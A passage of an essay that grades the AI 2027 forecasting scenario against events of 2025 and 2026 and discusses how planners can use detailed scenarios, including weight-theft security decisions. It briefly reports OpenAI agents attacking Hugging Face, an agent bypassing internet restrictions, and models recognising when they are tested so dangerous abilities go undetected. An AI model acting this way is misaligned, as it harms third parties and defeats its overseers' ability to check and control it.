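The authors recorded some misses. They had predicted no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, and they listed as a possible counterexample the time xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They also accepted a reader's point that companies were releasing their best models within weeks, whereas in the story OpenBrain keeps Agent-1 to itself for longer. One of them replied that he had forgotten to mention this in the post.

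Some predictions were too easy to earn much credit. AI 2027 describes developers training models to follow a written specification, which its authors concede was already true when they published. In *sorenj's shortform*, sorenj found METR's measure close to the scenario's path, and a commenter objected that events were still in the part of AI 2027 that was easy to predict. A reader of Second Thoughts made the same argument in more detail, dividing AI 2027 into ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden break after it. He thinks that success with the ordinary part does not make the break more likely. This goes slightly too far, because a scenario that had badly misjudged 2025 would have been less credible about 2027. But the grades for 2025 cannot confirm that AI will automate its own research.

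Self-grading adds a risk of leniency, although Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the research speed-up more harshly than their critics required. State of AI Report's annual *Predictions*, which is also self-graded, limits the risk by never editing a prediction after publication and by giving a reason for each verdict. It advises readers to be suspicious of forecasts it grades as partly right. Of its ten predictions for the year to 2026, it counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Its success rate is 20 per cent if partly right predictions earn no credit, 45 per cent if they earn half and 70 per cent if they earn full credit. Its strict hit rate over all 69 graded predictions is 48 per cent.

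### Other scorecards

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", can be checked against more years of events. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2025 that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the previous four years. It anticipated sweeping American controls on chip exports. It had AI reaching expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which was too late, since Meta's Cicero was already a strong player in 2022. It was also too pessimistic about propaganda, and Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI-written persuasion has been less effective than he feared. Nobody has given the scenario a pace multiplier, so its good reputation rests on readers' overall impressions.

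Todd compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

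Todd's own forecasts show the same pattern. In August 2025, he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies was probably too high. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, and so far it has not.

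Todd puts real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of AI 2027's pace, based on its authors' August update, and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved more slowly than the scenario projected but faster than nearly everyone else expected. Revenue is an exception because it exceeded the scenario's projection. AI 2027 projects $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

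The choice of period and questions affects such comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had predicted more benchmark progress in 2025 than occurred, but its author did not think they should change their views much. He also explains why benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about timelines. Someone may expect human-level AI to come late because they think progress on tests will be slow, or because they think high test scores will mean little in practice, and fast progress on tests refutes only the first reason.

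More concrete wording does not remove every dispute. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits the forecaster's own January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer it seemed to have failed, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.

### The authors' changing dates

The authors also publish forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. Since AI 2027 came out, those forecasts have moved later and then earlier.

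| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Explosive phase of AI progress | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (previously about 2030) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone because it can take over AI research as a whole, so the rows do not form one series.

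The later dates attracted the most press attention. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. That comparison exaggerates the change, because 2027 was the scenario's date and the authors' median forecasts were already later. Kokotajlo summarized events as going "somewhat slower" than the scenario.

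In April, his median moved about a year and a half earlier. It moved slightly earlier again in August, when AI Futures Project added forecasts based on revenue and the research speed-up. In November, the group published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes its conclusion that all the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

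The update came less than a year after the later dates were published, and it cites a METR report about Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change. The median moved by about three years largely because of this one report, so it was not well anchored before, and the new date depends on how reliable the report is.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimates that the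 pace has about doubled, and considers any multiple from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet make major contributions to training on its own. Staff who used the newest internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A 12-fold increase in one person's coding speed also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

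The 1.9 figure includes models that Anthropic had not released. Without the most recent of them, Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

AI Futures Project concluded that, if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. A rough check is possible with the scenario's own assumptions, that algorithms account for half of ordinary progress and that AI speeds up only that half:

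research speed-up = 1 + 2 × 0.8 × (overall pace − 1)

An overall pace of 2 gives a speed-up of 2.6. Dean's figures reach that level around January 2027, three months after METR's October 2026 estimate. At METR's lower limit of 1.3, the speed-up is about 1.5, which Dean expected around April 2026. At the upper limit of 3, it is 4.2, which he expected around March 2027. Reality could therefore be anywhere from six months behind the scenario to five months ahead. The research speed-up was the scenario's worst result in February and its best in November, partly because METR measured it differently.

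Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of what METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

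METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that a researcher in that position must withdraw. There is no sign that the offer affected the findings, and McCandlish says many of them match his own.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low as a guide to the future if automating more research speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

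### The sceptics' reply

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests with clear right answers make AI look much more capable than it is at ordinary work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, in which the tasks that AI completes reliably are far shorter than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than either projection, so the gap widened.

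OpenAI's research, published later in November, further supports the sceptics. According to Mother Jones, it has richer data than the report on Anthropic and finds only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. It also finds AI valuable to researchers, many of whom use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

These results don't refute METR. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which publishes less, and one company may really have accelerated more than another. But AI 2027 depends on AI taking over messy research work, and Naam's evidence bears more directly on that than a test index does. If the two companies had similar tools and only one accelerated, something other than AI may explain part of Anthropic's gain. The case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is therefore stronger than it was in February, but it still depends heavily on one company's partly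 hidden data. Mowshowitz, who broadly welcomes the earlier dates, puts the chance at a little under 50 per cent.

### When developers choose to slow down

A pace multiplier doesn't show whether progress was slow because of technical difficulty or because developers chose to wait, as some did in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another incident led OpenAI to suspend all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen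 Huang and President Trump did not.

So far the pauses have been too short to change the grade much. Two lost weeks are 2 to 3 per cent of the time since AI 2027 came out, and two lost months would be about a tenth. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, which *AI #196* calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. METR measured a doubling of pace at Anthropic over a period that includes the autumn's calls for restraint.

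A longer pause would make the November forecast hard to grade. The authors want such a pause, and their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the milestone does not arrive, the forecast will have failed after a two-week stop but not after a six-month one. Between those cases, the grade depends on what counts as "substantial", so a forecaster who wants a clear grade should set a numerical threshold before the year begins.

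## What can planners do with a detailed scenario?

Planners usually have to act before anyone can check a scenario's accuracy, and a detailed scenario makes this harder. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely but can make it more believable. Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

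### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second outcome cannot be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Similarly, the estimate for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption rose from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

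Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if that cause occurred. This higher figure then raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group cannot have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the invasion may have reminded the second group of a possibility the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low. A planner can learn from a scenario in the same way. Someone who reads AI 2027 and gives a 20 per cent chance to a theft of model weights with insider help must give at least 20 per cent to a theft by any method.

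Stories can also lead people to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. Security often fails like this. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, while AI 2027 follows a single theft. If each of the 38 had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 54 per cent.

### Ten steps at 80 per cent

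Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes this argument with much lower numbers. He supposes that AI 2027's darker ending depends on eight independent, unlikely steps and gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight happening is then about one in 26 billion. He says that he assumes independence for simplicity, but if all eight steps shared one cause and happened together or not at all, the probability would be 5 per cent.

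Real scenarios fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the ten steps has a 98 per cent chance. If progress is slow, each has a 26 per cent chance. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the whole story becomes much more likely:

each step: 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.80

all ten: 0.75 × 0.98^10 + 0.25 × 0.26^10 ≈ 0.61

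Many steps in AI 2027 share causes. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better AI researchers, and Dean derives hacking ability in 2027 from the research speed-up. The steps are therefore likely to fail together. Some steps also make others less likely. For example, the first theft leads OpenBrain to tighten its security, which makes a second theft harder.

Critics can also make a story look less likely by dividing it into more steps. Splitting the ten steps into twenty and giving each an 80 per cent chance lowers the story's chance to about 1 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each later one 95 per cent, the whole ten-step story has a 50 per cent chance. These calculations count a step no matter when it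 happens. If every step also had to happen in the right month, a story as detailed as AI 2027 would be very unlikely on any reasonable assumptions.

### Why write an unlikely story?

AI 2027 compares its scenario to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which can be useful even if no war happens. It also argues that working out a full scenario reveals questions and connections that a forecaster would otherwise miss. For example, Dean's figures for five companies' chip purchases in 2025 left implausibly few chips for the rest of the world, a conflict that could have gone unnoticed in a vaguer forecast.

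Concrete claims also invite disagreement. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander's hope that readers would find the AI 2027 scenario wrong and write their own. Lunt thought the scenario was very inaccurate, and he published his own predictions to create a public record that others could check. Readers can compare both dated accounts with events.

Marcus also complains that the scenario gives no probabilities for alternative paths, which is a stronger objection for a planner than his multiplication. The supplements include probability curves for superhuman coding, but he notes that only one of the three forecasts gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2027. A planner still needs probabilities for the events that affect a particular decision. A theft of model weights before 2030 may be more likely than not, even if the whole story has a chance well below 1 per cent.

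### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review summarises published work without new experiments, so its recommendations are expert judgement.

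The review mainly advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to plan around a single date. Planners should look for cases that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. Defence planners already do this for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also recommends conditional forecasts. An official judging whether a new security programme would help can learn much more from separate estimates of the chance of theft with and without the programme than from a single estimate of 20 per cent.

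Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal because they reflect physical resources and hardware economics. They rate specific timeline predictions low. These ratings concern how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They also note that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Dean's results fit this well, since he came close on OpenAI's fleet but was far off on the largest known training run.

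The review calls for outsiders to test influential models by repeating the calculations, varying the assumptions and looking for ways the predictions could fail. The testers should be independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict. To test compute forecasts, they also need independent data. Dean took his trend in chip performance from Epoch AI, which also supplied most of the later figures used to check his forecast, so one error could affect both the forecast and the check.

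Planners should also set triggers for reconsidering their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so when AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it largely automates more than half of AI research. They advise against tying triggers to a fixed response, because people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives and the right response depends on circumstances. AI has already passed professional exams and many difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

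### Testing a plan against several futures

Planners who use contrasting scenarios, as Shell does, look for measures that work reasonably well in all of them, then decide which others make sense only in some. Their choices can depend heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants in war games held in 2024 gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

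The review offers three contrasting views for such tests. "Scaling maximalists" expect more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the review considers AI 2027 the most detailed public version of this view. "Paradigm shift advocates" think current methods need important new ideas, which could take until the 2030s, the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may expect rapid technical progress but think businesses will adopt it slowly. For data-centre security, the skeptics' future can be as dangerous as the maximalists', because a state may want to steal a powerful model long before it changes the economy. The review therefore advises officials to base security policy on what models can do rather than on how widely people use them.

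The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes a simpler division. Drawing on scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it says that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of energy or data could cause the slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research could cause the acceleration. Compute therefore matters mainly as a possible limit on progress. The report's treatment of security is largely about the harm that AI-assisted cyberattacks could do.

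AI 2027 instead gives dated figures for both. A planner can use the three broad paths to check whether a security budget makes sense in different futures. To decide when to start spending, the planner also needs dates and lead times, which only a more detailed scenario provides.

The two approaches work best together. Limiting the data that leaves a model's servers is useful on all three paths, since companies will have secrets to protect even if progress slows. A site that can resist a state's top-priority operation costs far more and makes research harder. The case for it is strongest if progress accelerates.

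### When to fund a data centre that can resist a state

A planner in January 2027 might have to decide when to fund such a site, which Dean assumes takes 12 months to build. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, 22 months after the scenario was published. Dividing 22 months by estimates of the pace of real progress relative to the scenario gives a range of possible dates for such a theft.

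| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Date of theft | Latest start for a 12-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | February 2027 | February 2026 |
| 65% | February 2028 | February 2027 |
| 50% | December 2028 | December 2027 |

The range is rough because a pace multiplier measures AI progress, while a government can attempt a theft at any time. The planner also has to allow for no theft and could, for illustration, assign probabilities of 10, 30 and 25 per cent to the three dates and 35 per cent to no theft before 2030.

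The planner is already too late to prevent a theft in February 2027, and could wait until December and still be ready for the last date. The reason to start now is the 30 per cent chance of a theft in February 2028. Suppose the finished site would stop 80 per cent of thefts that would otherwise succeed, and that starting 11 months earlier costs an extra $100 million in interest, running costs and slower research. Then:

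reduction in the chance of theft: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

loss at which an early start pays: $100 million ÷ 0.24 ≈ $420 million

If the planner gave February 2028 only a 3 per cent chance, the threshold would rise to about $4.2 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. But the developer still has its model after a theft, so the loss depends on how much of its lead disappears, which is much harder to estimate in dollars.

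Sarma and colleagues think it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true of a general decision to prepare, but here a three-year delay would let the planner postpone the whole project. They advise basing security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared does much more harm than building testing capacity too early. This argument is weaker for an expensive, highly restricted data centre than for the tests they have in mind. They also warn that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution.

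A planner who waits for a warning before starting the whole project needs a trigger that comes at least 12 months before the theft. In AI 2027 that means by February 2026, when Dean's figures imply a research speed-up of about 1.4 and a hacking horizon of a little over an hour. AISI's tests and METR's report on Anthropic provided good evidence by the end of 2026 that AI had passed both levels. The two triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest would probably come too late, because in AI 2027 the theft happens a month before AI surpasses the best human programmers.

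Splitting the project reduces the cost of a false alarm. Suppose design, staff vetting and orders for special equipment take the first six months and a small part of the budget. If the planner funds these now, construction can wait until August 2027 and still finish by February 2028. Three events would then justify an earlier review:

- An AI system breaks into a test network that security staff are actively defending.
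- Outside researchers find that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at a second leading developer.
- A government or developer confirms that a state has tried to steal a leading model's weights.

The third event may come after a successful theft, since a government could easily take more than a month to discover one. The first depends on tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. The planner should therefore review the decision in August even if none of the three events has happened. If the evidence still points to a slower pace then, construction can wait until June 2028 and still finish by December.

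### How a forecast can change events

A planner who builds the site may prevent the theft that the scenario predicts. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Compute forecasts could have a similar effect if developers order more chips because they expect their rivals to do so.

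Marcus fears that AI 2027 has sped up the race its authors want to slow. He argues that it helps AI companies raise money by making powerful AI seem imminent, and that its story of conflict encourages hawks in the United States and China. He notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it, but he does not identify a decision that it changed. The scenario probably had little effect on spending in 2025, because companies had announced much of that spending before it came out.

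Security decisions may be easier to influence, because a few people at one company can make them. Anthropic announced limits on the bandwidth out of its systems in May 2025, a month after AI 2027 appeared. But such a project probably takes longer than a month to plan and carry out, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the scenario influenced it.

The AI 2027 team also hopes to help steer the world towards a better future, which can conflict with its aim of predictive accuracy. If developers read about the scenario's theft of model weights and improve their security enough to prevent it, a grader will mark the prediction wrong. A conditional forecast avoids part of this problem. For example, a forecaster could give one probability of theft if security for the best model's weights stays at level 3 and another if it reaches level 5. To grade either forecast, outsiders would need to know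 which level the developer had reached, and no public audit yet shows this.
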